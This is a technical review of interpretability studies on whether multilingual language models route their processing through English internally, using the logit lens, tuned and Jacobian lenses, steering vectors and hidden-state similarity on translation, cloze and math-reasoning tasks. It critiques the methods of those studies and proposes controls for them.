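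### English first, then Chinese

On the translation and cloze tasks, all three model sizes showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rose sharply, then declined while the Chinese word's slowly increased. The Chinese word overtook the English one late and rose steeply over the last five layers. When the answers were in German, French or Russian, the English word also rose before the word in the target language.

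For translation into Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases:

| Layers | Leading language | Entropy | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None | About 14 bits | About 20% |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low | Rises to about 30% |

*Entropy* measures how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

$$H^{(j)} = -\sum_t P^{(j)}(t)\,\log_2 P^{(j)}(t)$$

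If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 15 bits. The 14 bits in the early layers is equivalent to about 16,000 equally likely tokens, so the lens recovers almost nothing from those layers. In the second phase, the entropy of one to two bits is equivalent to only two to four equally likely tokens, so the state already points to a few words, and the English answer is the most likely of them.

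Wendler and colleagues also plotted each run as a path on a two-dimensional map, where a state lies close to a word if the lens gives that word a high probability. English and Chinese words formed separate clusters, and the paths for German-to-Chinese translation passed through the English cluster on their way to the Chinese one. The middle states therefore seem to lie close to English words in general as well as to the correct English word. But the map is based on the same lens probabilities, so it isn't independent evidence for the result.

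### Why a concept and not a word

The English lead alone can't separate a lexical English pivot from an English-biased concept space, so Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each hidden state affects the token scores at all. They call this quantity *token energy*:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of the output matrix $U$ for token $t$. The squared cosine is 1 if two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. The numerator measures how well the state aligns with the vocabulary on average, and the denominator measures how well the tokens do. An energy of 100% means the state aligns with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. At 20%, $E^2$ is 0.04, so the state's average squared cosine is a twenty-fifth of the value for a typical token.

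Token energy stayed near 20% during the English phase and rose only when Chinese replaced English. If English were a lexical pivot, token energy should already have been high in the English phase. Wendler and colleagues infer that the middle layers hold a concept, together with information about the context and the target language. In their view, the lens shows "flower" because, of all the words for that concept, the English one is nearest to it, which makes English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

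They illustrate the idea with a simplified sphere. One axis separates English words from Chinese ones, another orders concepts such as sweetness, and a third holds everything irrelevant to the next token. A state starts at the pole, at right angles to every word, then turns towards the concept and finally towards the Chinese side. English words score higher in the middle layers because their vectors have a larger component along the concept axis.

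The sketch leaves open where the English bias comes from. The concept itself may be biased toward English, or it may be neutral but align better with the output vectors for English words. Either would make "flower" the nearest word, but only a bias in the concept would be likely to change how the model reasons about flowers.

The argument from token energy also has gaps. Token energy is only about 30% even in the last layers, where the model is definitely producing a word, so the contrast with the middle layers is modest. The measure uses a random token as its baseline, and the value for a random direction would be a useful comparison. Llama 2 also uses different vectors for input and output tokens. If it stored "flower" in a form close to its input vectors, token energy could stay low even if the model were pivoting through the English word. The evidence favours a pivot through concepts,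 but does not rule out one through words.

### Repetition and Estonian

When Llama 2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word, or faster. In the other main languages, the English word's probability still rose first, but that of the word to be repeated rose earlier than in the translation and cloze tasks.

Wendler and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2 having whole-word tokens for their Chinese words, but their Estonian test counts against that explanation. Llama 2 has almost no such tokens for Estonian, yet Estonian overtook English in the middle layers of the repetition task, much as Chinese did. Perhaps the model copied the next piece of text from the prompt.

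Translation into Estonian followed the usual order, with English in the middle layers and Estonian in the last ones, although the model succeeded less often than in the other languages. In the cloze task, which the model always failed, the Estonian answer had a probability slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens decoded English. This small probability may be stray probability on short first tokens, so it does not show that the model found the answer and then failed to put it into Estonian.

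### Does the internal language follow the training text?

Mistral-7B, another English-dominated model, gave results consistent with Llama 2's in the Chinese tests, so the pattern isn't limited to one family of models. Testing whether English training text causes the pattern requires models trained on a different mix of languages.

Zhong and colleagues compared three models with 13 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further, mostly on Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The last three columns show which language was dominant in the middle layers for each answer language.

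| Model | Training text | Japanese answer | French answer | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2,000 billion tokens, 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2's, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Both, English ahead | Both, English ahead |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens, half English, half Japanese | Mainly Japanese | English ahead | Japanese well ahead |

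When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences, English was almost absent from its middle layers. Comparing Llama 2 with Swallow is even more useful, because Swallow is Llama 2 with further training. Llama 2's training text contained about 2 billion Japanese tokens, and the further training added about 90 billion. Japanese therefore makes up only about 4% of Swallow's total training text, yet it is clearly visible in the middle layers. The text a model was trained on last may affect these layers more than the overall mix of its training text does.

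LLM-jp's results for French and Chinese suggest that a model with two strong languages uses the one closer to the answer. The Chinese result may simply reflect the characters that Japanese and Chinese words often share, since a state that leads to a Chinese word may also give a high score to its Japanese counterpart. Swallow is an exception, because in translation between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable when the answer was French. Zhong and colleagues wonder whether Swallow's training text contained French–Chinese word pairs. Shared characters might explain the exception instead, since the word to translate is Chinese when the answer is French, and traces of that word could raise the score for similar Japanese characters.

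A model's internal language may also affect the content of its answers. Zhong and colleagues asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the new school term starts in Japan. Llama 2's middle layers favoured "nine" or "September", when American schools usually start, and the correct answer, April (the fourth month), appeared only in later layers. "Nine" appeared at one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp. This is one example, and "September" may be the most common answer in Llama 2's training text. Asking the question in English would help separate the two explanations. If Llama 2 also favoured "September" in English, its knowledge would be a more likely cause than switching between languages.

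Zhong and colleagues also tried to isolate the change from English to Japanese. For 30 Swallow prompts, they subtracted the hidden state at layer 26, where English was usually the most probable language, from the state at layer 40, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to a layer-26 state changed its top words from English to Japanese. Most of the average difference was in a small number of its 5,120 components. They interpret these components as representing the language and the rest as representing meaning. But states may change between layers 26 and 40 even when the answer stays in English. Subtracting the average change for English answers would show how much of the difference is specific to Japanese.

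Newer multilingual models also show less English. Bayazit and colleagues ran over 16,000 translation prompts in nine languages, with English as neither source nor target. In Llama 2 7B, the English word often kept a fairly high probability. That probability was lower in Aya-23 8B and lower still in Apertus 8B, a recent multilingual model from Switzerland, where the target word also rose earlier. The three models differ in more than their training languages, so this is only a correlation. Fine-tuning as a chat assistant seems to matter less. Bayazit and colleagues found that it caused little systematic change, though they had expected it to strengthen English in the middle layers because the training examples are often mostly in English.

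A model's output language can change in the last few layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* applied the lens to the first token of written reasoning in three models. Two of them, a Swallow model and CAT-Thinking, had similar curves through most layers, but in the last few, Swallow shifted to English tokens and CAT-Thinking to non-English ones. A researcher looking only at the middle layers could hardly have predicted which model would write in English.

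#### Two apparent counterexamples

Some studies have looked for English and not found it. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English and Swahili in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The lens almost never showed the English equivalents of Swahili words describing social groups. On average, the English word's best rank was worse than 40,000th in a vocabulary of about 150,000.

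But the position matters, because the logit lens estimates the *next* token and the test used the hidden state at the descriptor itself. There is little reason to expect a model to predict "old" right after the Swahili word for "old", even if it represents the word in English terms. Such a small model may also have learned little Swahili. The result is therefore weak evidence against latent English.

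*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) studied models that answer a question from documents in several languages and cite one of them by a single digit. The logit lens did not show models starting with the digit of an incorrect English document and then switching to that of the correct document in the target language, as it might if models generally turned to English first. Choosing a source is different from naming a concept, so this result doesn't contradict the word tasks, but it does suggest that even if English comes first when models produce words, it need not come first in other decisions.

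### Which words pass through English in free text

Word tasks test one word at a time, usually a noun. Schut and colleagues instead had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but showed no English counterpart for the grammatical words "du" and "le".

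To count such cases, Schut and colleagues used 72 target words, with ten prompts for each in every language. GPT-4o wrote the material and native speakers corrected it. The prompts were open-ended, so "She took a" could lead to "bus" or "walk". Each model wrote 720 sentences. For every word, GPT-4o then picked the closest match from the English words that the lens had decoded and scored its similarity from 1 to 5. A word counted as passing through English if its match scored 4 (close synonym) or 5 (exact translation). Schut and colleagues checked 100 of these judgements by hand.

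The results for Mandarin are below. The last column shows how many of the Mandarin target words each tokenizer represents as a single token.

| Model | Main training languages | Words that passed through English | Single-token target words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% | 50 of 64 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% | 0 of 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% | 35 of 64 |
| Aya-23 35B | 23 | 41% | 47 of 64 |

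The English share falls as the number of training languages rises, as one would expect if it follows the training mix. Tokenization doesn't explain how the models rank, because Gemma has the most single-token Mandarin words and also the highest English share. Wendler and colleagues' suggestion about ready-made tokens would predict the opposite.

The number of languages is not a full explanation either. French and German are main training languages for both Mixtral and Llama, but across the four languages tested, Mixtral's share ranged from 63% to 71% and Llama's from 51% to 58%. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Mixtral doesn't clearly fit this explanation, because it has about 141 billion parameters in total, twice as many as Llama, although it uses only about 39 billion for any one token.

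Across the four models, nouns and verbs were most likely to pass through English. In Aya and Llama, prepositions, articles and conjunctions such as "and" rarely did. Pronouns sometimes did, as in a Dutch sentence where the lens showed "they".

One possible reason is that the model chooses meanings in an English-like space but handles grammar in the output language. Another is that grammatical words are harder to match. The French "du" often corresponds to two English words, "of the", and sometimes to none. The scoring also allowed fairly loose matches. One of the examples given to GPT-4o counts "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" (on which). A fairer comparison would use only grammatical words with a clear English equivalent, such as the Dutch "en" (and).

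Qian and Scherrer applied the logit lens just before a model began translating an English sentence into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The total probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33, so grammatical words were a large part of the English phase in this test. The result may apply only to the start of a translation, because the prompt contained English and many English sentences begin with a word like "the".

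Schut and colleagues also saw "growing" in the middle layers several tokens before Llama produced the Dutch verb "kweken" (to grow), and they suggest that the model may plan words in English. But the prompt, "Ze telen hun eigen" (They grow their own), already contained "telen", another verb for "to grow", so the lens may have shown an English version of that verb instead.

### Steering with English and other languages

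The lens can show that an English word is present without showing that the model uses it. Schut and colleagues therefore added vectors to the hidden states to change what the models wrote. To make a vector for "animal" in Dutch, they took hidden states from ten Dutch sentences that contained the word and subtracted states from sentences that did not. A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. At a given layer, the intervention is

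$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma_{\text{topic}}\, v_{\text{topic}} + \gamma_{\text{lang}}\, v_{\text{lang}}$$

They chose the strengths $\gamma$ on a separate set of five words. A trial succeeded if the sentence included the target word and did not turn into stuttering or nonsense.

Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, outperforming even those made from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal space and conclude that the models choose content words in a space close to English.

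A neutral space could produce the same result if the English vectors were more accurate. For example, the direction for "animal" could be identical in all languages, but the states for Dutch sentences could vary twice as much around it as those for English sentences because the model handles Dutch less well. The average over ten Dutch sentences would then have twice the random error and steer less reliably. Using 100 sentences per language would test this, because it would reduce random error but not a real English bias.

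The published comparison also uses the layers where steering worked best. On average, steering succeeded at only 20% to 40% of the layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Results for a layer fixed in advance would be more convincing.

Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Random error alone could produce that figure even if the underlying direction were the same. If each vector is a shared part $c$ plus unrelated error of squared length $\sigma^2$, the expected cosine is roughly

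$$\frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which is 0.8 when error makes up a fifth of the squared length. However, Schut and colleagues could raise the similarity by adding a language vector, so at least part of the difference is systematic.

They also blended hidden states from two versions of a question about capitals, such as the English and Dutch versions for Canada. Accuracy with the blend generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages. This suggests that the models represent a fact in much the same way in both languages and add the language as a separable component. All four models tended to answer the blended questions in English. That may reflect an English-centred concept space, but a general preference for English output would have the same effect.

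Schut and colleagues propose that a model may encode a concept in several forms and use only some of them when it writes, which would reconcile their results with those from Llama 2. The word tasks might reveal a shared form, while steering depends on the forms that influence the output. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly.

### Can the lens be trusted about language?

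The evidence for latent English depends heavily on the raw logit lens, and other ways of reading the same states give different answers. Each has a bias of its own:

| Method | How it reads a hidden state | Bias to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | Applies the output step directly | Towards words with long or well-aligned output vectors |
| Tuned lens | First converts the state into a predicted final state | Towards the language of the final output |
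| Language clusters | Compares the state with states from texts in each language | Towards the language of the prompt |
| Jacobian lens | First applies the average effect of later layers | Towards the languages in the averaging texts |

#### Frequency and geometry

English might lead in the raw lens because of the output matrix rather than the hidden state. The score of a token is

$$u_t \cdot h = \lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_t$$

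so a token with a longer vector scores higher at the same (acute) angle. In Llama 2 70B, the token vectors have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Suppose that a state is equally aligned with 花 and "flower", that 花 has a vector of average length, and that the one for "flower" is one standard deviation longer. If 花 scores 12, "flower" scores about 13.8, which makes it six times as likely. The lens would show a clear English lead although the state favours neither language.

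Researchers can check whether English token vectors are longer. Scaling all token vectors to the same length before applying the lens removes any effect of length on the scores. Subtracting each token's average score over unrelated prompts would also remove a general advantage of frequent words.

A bias toward frequent English words can't explain why the lens gives "flower" when the prompt is about flowers and "mountain" when it is about mountains, so the state must contain the concept. The same output matrix also ranks 花 first in the last layers, so it doesn't automatically favor English. But its geometry could explain which of two words for the same concept ranks higher when the state is nearly neutral between them, and that ranking is what distinguishes an English-biased concept space from a language-neutral representation.

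Small technical choices can also change logit lens results. Trinley and colleagues apply the lens without the usual normalisation of the hidden state, which affects how concentrated the probabilities are at each layer. They also ignore probabilities below 0.1, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Wendler and colleagues.

#### The tuned lens

A second objection is that middle layers may store information in a different format from the final layer, which would make the raw lens's output misleading. The *tuned lens* is meant to correct this. It learns a conversion $A_j h + b_j$ for each layer that predicts the final hidden state, then applies the output step to that prediction.

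Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens. If a middle state contains "flower" but the model goes on to write 花, the lens is trained to turn "flower" into 花, which would remove the English step they were looking for.

Bayazit and colleagues' results fit this concern. On exam questions in languages other than English, the tuned lens gave less probability to English and more to the language of the task than the raw lens did. But the same shift would occur if the raw lens had exaggerated English and the tuned lens had corrected it. A tuned lens can therefore show when the output becomes predictable, but its failure to show English is not evidence that English was absent.

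#### Comparing language clusters

Bayazit and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the output matrix. At each layer, they used a Gaussian mixture model to represent the hidden states from texts in each language as a cluster, then calculated which language's cluster a new state most probably belonged to.

This method found less English than the raw lens. The difference was largest in the third quarter of the layers for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In those layers, the raw lens still gave English considerable weight, while the clusters already favoured the language of the question. In Apertus, when the leading cluster was not in the language of the question, it was almost never English.

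The two methods gave different results even during training. Bayazit and colleagues followed OLMo-2, a mostly English model, through its published training checkpoints. Its language clusters were distinct from the earliest checkpoint, but the decoded text tended moderately towards the wrong language, and this tendency grew slowly during training. So a state can lie in the Turkish region of the space, for example, and still decode as English.

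The cluster method has a weakness too. It is trained on states that the model forms while reading Turkish, so it counts anything left over from the Turkish prompt, such as its script or typical tokens, as Turkish. It may detect the language of the question but miss an English-like answer in the same state. Its lower English readings show that a claim about "the" internal language depends on the method, but they don't refute the lens.

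#### The Jacobian lens and the hidden remainder

The raw lens also misses any part of a state that doesn't align with output vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, offers a decoder that recovers more of it. For each layer, the *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the final states at the same and later positions:

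$$J_j = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\partial h_{i'}^{(m)}}{\partial h_i^{(j)}}\right], \quad i' \geq i \qquad\qquad P_J^{(j)}(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_j\, h_i^{(j)})\right)_t$$

Here $m$ is the last layer, and the mean is over positions and 1,000 varied texts. The raw lens is the special case in which $J_j$ is the identity. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable words in earlier layers. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the final output. On prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the study found that the tuned lens tended to skip those steps and show the answer.

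One experiment is directly relevant to the argument from token energy. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part that a few Jacobian-lens words could express and a remainder. The word-like part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the word-like part of the chosen concept's vector with that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

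So a small part of a state can largely determine what the model names. This supports the lens against the objection that it captures too little to matter, but it also weakens the case against a lexical pivot. Low token energy shows that most of the state isn't word-like, but the word-like part may be the part the model uses. The experiment required a verbal answer, which depends on words, so it can't establish what happens in Llama 2's translation tasks.

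Researchers using the Jacobian lens to look for latent English should choose the averaging texts carefully. If most of them are in English, the average will mainly describe how states lead to English words, and the lens may overdetect English. Computing the lens separately on English, Chinese and mixed texts would show how much the choice matters. If "flower" appears before 花 with all three versions, the lens is much less likely to explain the result.

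## Applying the logit lens to mathematical reasoning

An MGSM answer is the same numeral in every language, so the logit lens can show the layer where the answer forms but not which language the model is working in. Tokenizers can also make the number itself ambiguous. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 split numbers into single digits, so a model about to write 18 first predicts "1", which also begins 11 and 150. Llama 3 puts up to three digits into one token, which avoids the problem for most MGSM answers.

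### Finding answers before the model writes them

Liu and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to study silent calculation on MGSM. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, and tested them in all eleven languages. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a full trace in the language of the question, and the researchers divide it into sentences.
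2. They keep only the beginning of the trace. For MGSM they cut it at every 10%, starting from nothing, and for Multilingual AIME at every 5%.
3. They close the trace and add a short prefix that makes the model give a number immediately. They sample up to ten answers.
4. They check whether the answer is right and whether that number already appeared in the visible part of the trace.

The latent reasoning score described earlier combines the two checks by counting only correct answers that the model could not have copied from the visible trace. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems after seeing 40% of its trace, and the correct answer is already visible for a quarter of the problems it solves. Truncating the trace at this point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the score averages these values over all truncation points.

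| Problems | Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 7B | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| MGSM | 14B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| MGSM | 32B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Multilingual AIME | 7B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multilingual AIME | 32B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On MGSM, most of the correct answers the model gained at early and intermediate cuts came before the answer's number appeared in the trace. On the competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model rarely produced the correct answer before it appeared in the trace. Its English traces for those problems averaged 235 sentences, compared with about ten for MGSM.

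Some false matches are possible, because a 5 in the trace may be the number of apples in a problem rather than its answer. Liu and colleagues consider this rare, since only 38 of the 250 MGSM answers have a single digit.

A bigger problem is that the score falls when a model writes its answer early, even if it could also have reached the answer without writing it. In the table, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model is slightly more accurate on cut traces in Chinese than in German, but it scores lower in Chinese because it writes the answer sooner. The effect is much larger in a comparison of three models derived from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5: the ordinary chat version, the R1-distilled model, and Nemotron, which Liu and colleagues describe as trained with reinforcement learning.

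| MGSM, English / Swahili | Accuracy averaged over cuts | Answer already visible, averaged over cuts | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chat | 0.70 / 0.41 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
| R1-distilled | 0.75 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.30 |
| Nemotron | 0.88 / 0.34 | 0.82 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.18 |

Nemotron often writes the right answer within the first fifth of its trace and then keeps checking it. As a result, its latent reasoning score is higher in Swahili than in English, although it is far more accurate in English. Liu and colleagues conclude that the amount of silent reasoning varies across languages in all three models, but Nemotron's score mostly reflects its habit of writing the answer early. Accuracy at the 0% cut avoids this problem because none of the trace is visible.

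### Recall or calculation

A model that answers correctly without a trace may have memorised the problem. Liu and colleagues tested for this on the questions that each model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. In one test, they changed a single number slightly, so that the old answer became wrong, and counted how often the model still gave the old answer in any of ten attempts. In the other, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the question but keep its numbers and answer.

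| Without a trace | English | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer after a changed number, 7B | 31% | 51% | 52% |
| Old answer after a changed number, 32B | 32% | 47% | 37% |
| Right answer after rewording, 7B | 70% | 64% | 45% |
| Right answer after rewording, 32B | 81% | 85% | 83% |

When the 32-billion-parameter model could write a new trace, it gave the old answer in only 20% of the English cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly calculate.

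The number test may overstate memorisation. About 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged, and the model had ten chances to produce a match. If the attempts were independent, a 3.5% chance of a match on each would be enough to give a rate of 30%. A model could reach that without having seen the problem, by guessing numbers of roughly the right size.

However, the test can't establish that the model calculated, because the researchers counted only how often it gave the old answer, not how often it gave the new correct one. A model that responded to the edited question with a random number would pass. The rewording test can't establish this either, since a model could recognise a familiar problem from its numbers and story. It also needs a second run of the unchanged questions. A model with a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt has only a 65% chance of solving it at least once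 in ten attempts, so some of the failures after rewording would have happened anyway. Templates with new numbers and computed answers give a cleaner test.

### The answer's rank in each layer

Liu and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the rank of the answer's first token in the whole vocabulary. Within each model, the curves of rank by layer had very similar shapes across the eleven languages. In the larger models, the answer was already prominent in intermediate layers. Liu and colleagues interpret the similarity between languages as a sign that the model forms its solution in much the same way in each one.

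The curves could look alike simply because a number should follow the prefix. Qwen2.5 has about 150,000 vocabulary entries, but once a layer predicts that a digit comes next, the ten digits can take the top ten places. If their order were random, the correct digit would have an average rank of 5.5. A rise from 50,000th place to about 5th would then show only that the model predicts a number, and only the last few places would depend on the problem.

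The accuracies support this suspicion. Averaged over all cuts, the 32-billion-parameter model solves about twice as many problems in English as in Swahili. If the curves mainly followed the solution, the Swahili curve should lag well behind the English one. A better measure would rank the correct digit among the ten digits only, or compare it with the first digit of another problem's answer.

Even a perfect rank curve would not identify the model's internal language. A language-neutral representation and a space centred on English would both produce similar curves, and separate pathways could too if each needed about the same number of layers.

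### Is the shared pathway English?

The claim that this shared process is centred on English is based on a second measurement. For each problem and cut, Liu and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the visible trace and computed its cosine similarity with the state at the same percentage of the English trace. States for high-resource languages, including Chinese and Russian, were more similar to the English states than those for Japanese, Swahili or Telugu were.

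Liu and colleagues separated problems the model solved in at least one of ten attempts from those it never solved, to check whether a shared final number explained the similarity. Hidden states for German were almost as close to those for English on unsolved problems as on solved ones. Thai states were closer to English on solved problems. Swahili states were not very close to English on either, and were relatively more similar to those of other languages. They conclude that latent reasoning converges towards an English-centred pathway, mainly in high-resource languages and on solved problems.

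The German result makes a shared final answer an unlikely explanation. But for solved and unsolved problems alike, the questions contain the same numerals across languages, and the traces often contain the same equations, such as 2 × 3 = 6. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3, the states for "5+3" and "two plus six" were more similar than the states for expressions with different values. Two traces that have reached the same subtotal should therefore have more similar states, whatever language the model works in.

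The cuts also don't match up the content of the traces across languages. The 14-billion-parameter model's median MGSM trace has 10 sentences in English and 18 in Swahili, so the halfway point is the fifth sentence in English and the ninth in Swahili. Some of the distance between the two languages could come from comparing different stages of the solution. Punctuation may also contribute, because the last token of a sentence is often a full stop, which German shares with English and Japanese does not. It can't be the main factor, since Swahili uses the same full stop as English and Chinese does not.

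#### Mismatched problems

A cosine similarity of 0.8 means little without knowing how similar unrelated problems are. Wu and colleagues measured this for 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs that professionals had translated. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were *not* translations of each other:

$$\text{mean}_i \cos\left(h_i^{zh}, h_i^{en}\right) - \text{mean}_{i \neq k} \cos\left(h_i^{zh}, h_k^{en}\right)$$

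Translations were still more similar than the baseline, most clearly in the middle layers. The same was true of BLOOM, a multilingual model with no dominant training language, in which the logit lens showed no clear internal language. Translations can therefore be highly similar without English as the internal language.

Liu and colleagues report no baseline similarity for mismatched pairs. For mathematics, the most useful pairs would be different problems with the same answer, because subtracting their similarity would also remove the effect of the shared answer.

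#### Centred vectors

A model's hidden states often share a large component that does not depend on the text. If that component's squared length is four times that of the problem-specific part, the states for two unrelated problems have a cosine similarity of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Subtracting the average state removes the shared component. Subtracting each language's own average also removes any constant difference between languages, so the remaining similarity reflects the individual problems.

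#### Every language as the reference

Liu and colleagues compared similarity to English with the average similarity to the other nine languages, but that average includes Swahili and Telugu, which may lower it. German could be closer to French than to English even if its average similarity to the other languages is lower than its similarity to English. A separate comparison with Chinese is the most important, because Qwen2.5 comes from a Chinese company and DeepSeek's distillation used English and Chinese traces. In Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model that Wu and colleagues tested, the middle layers favoured Chinese words even when the input was English.

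A full table of language pairs could still be misleading if the model represents some languages less precisely. Suppose that the centred state for a problem is a neutral part of squared length 1 plus unrelated noise of squared length $\sigma^2$, which is 0.1 in English, 0.2 in German and French, and 1.0 in Swahili. The expected similarity between languages $a$ and $b$ is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_a^2)(1+\sigma_b^2)}}$$

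This gives 0.87 for German and English, 0.83 for German and French, and 0.67 for Swahili and English. Every language is closest to English, although the underlying representation does not favour any language. Paraphrases can be used to correct for this. Two German paraphrases of the same problem would have a similarity of 1/1.2 = 0.83, and two English ones 1/1.1 = 0.91. Dividing the German–English similarity by $\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.91}$ gives 1, so the apparent distance disappears. Liu and colleagues' reworded MGSM questions could serve this purpose.

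The noise model doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' Swahili result, since it predicts that Swahili, too, should be closest to English. The result also doesn't fit a pathway through English for all languages. Liu and colleagues suggest that Swahili has a more autonomous space. The language model may also have misread many of the Swahili questions.

Overall, their data make it plausible that high-resource languages share much of the computation. The case for English at its centre is much weaker.

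### Number words and scripts

Number words, unlike numerals, belong to a particular language. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3 1,123 unfinished sums and products, such as "8=5+", and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the answer as a numeral ("3") and as an English word ("three"). The two were about equally likely until around layer 25 of 32, after which the numeral was more likely. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model handles arithmetic in a space that English number words help to anchor.

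They didn't track number words in any other language, so "drei" might have shown up as strongly as "three". A follow-up could pose the sum in a German word problem and compare "three", "drei", "trois" and "tres", each against a word for a wrong number in the same language.

Logic puzzles avoid numerals. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and records the script of the top-ranked token at each layer. On Hindi puzzles with two, five or eight people, Latin script dominated the hidden layers of a 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. The puzzles require reasoning, but the measure is coarse because Latin script includes Spanish and program code as well as English, and a top-ranked token may have nothing to do with the solution.

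### Two-step questions

Two-step factual questions have an intermediate answer that is a word. To name the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, a model needs the United States and then Washington. The country's name appears in neither the question nor the answer, so if researchers can read it from a hidden state, they can check which language it is in.

In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues translated 82,020 such questions from English into seven languages and studied the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They estimated which neurons influenced the answer most on 100 questions, then projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary. This works like the logit lens, but it projects fixed weights instead of a hidden state. One neuron that responds to the United States promotes "USA" and the Chinese 美国, and another promotes "Washington" and 华盛顿.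 Disabling the 50 most important neurons brought accuracy close to zero, while disabling random ones had almost no effect.

The same neurons were active for questions in several languages, which suggests a shared concept. These neurons mainly promote words in English and Chinese, Qwen's strongest languages, even though the questions also came in Arabic and Italian. That would fit a concept space closer to the dominant training languages. But a neuron's weights are the same for every question, so they can't show which language the whole hidden state was closest to while the model answered in Italian.

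Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, built 82,020 questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish from Wikidata, using templates in each language instead of translations. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and kept only cases in which the model could answer each of the two steps separately. The model also had to fail two incomplete questions in all five languages, such as "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?", which leaves out the step through his country. A model that answers "Ottawa" may be using an association instead of two steps. For Llama in Korean, 7,106 items passed these checks, and the model answered the full question correctly on 2,467 (35%).

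To check whether a state contained the intermediate answer, Kim and colleagues copied it into a new prompt and let the model continue. A state from a Korean question about the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's country produced "Australia: Australia is a country in the southern hemisphere". The English output may not be evidence of latent English, because the new prompt listed English entries such as Syria and Samsung, which make an English continuation more likely. The Korean question also contained "Rod Laver" in Latin letters, because the starting names were kept in English in every language. The method is suitable for Kim and colleagues' purpose, which is only to show that the state contains the country. To find out which language the state represents the country in, a researcher would have to write the names in Korean and repeat the decoding with Korean, English and Chinese prompts.

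The decoding was also inconsistent across trials. The researchers accepted an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) if the country appeared in at least one of five trials. Eight heads specific to Korean in Llama met this threshold, but only one would have met a threshold of three trials.

Both studies suggest that the model relies substantially on the same heads across languages, though their results seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that 70% of the ten most important heads were the same in four languages. Kim and colleagues found language-specific sets with almost no overlap, but only after removing the heads that mattered in all five languages. Disabling that common set did more damage than disabling any language-specific set.

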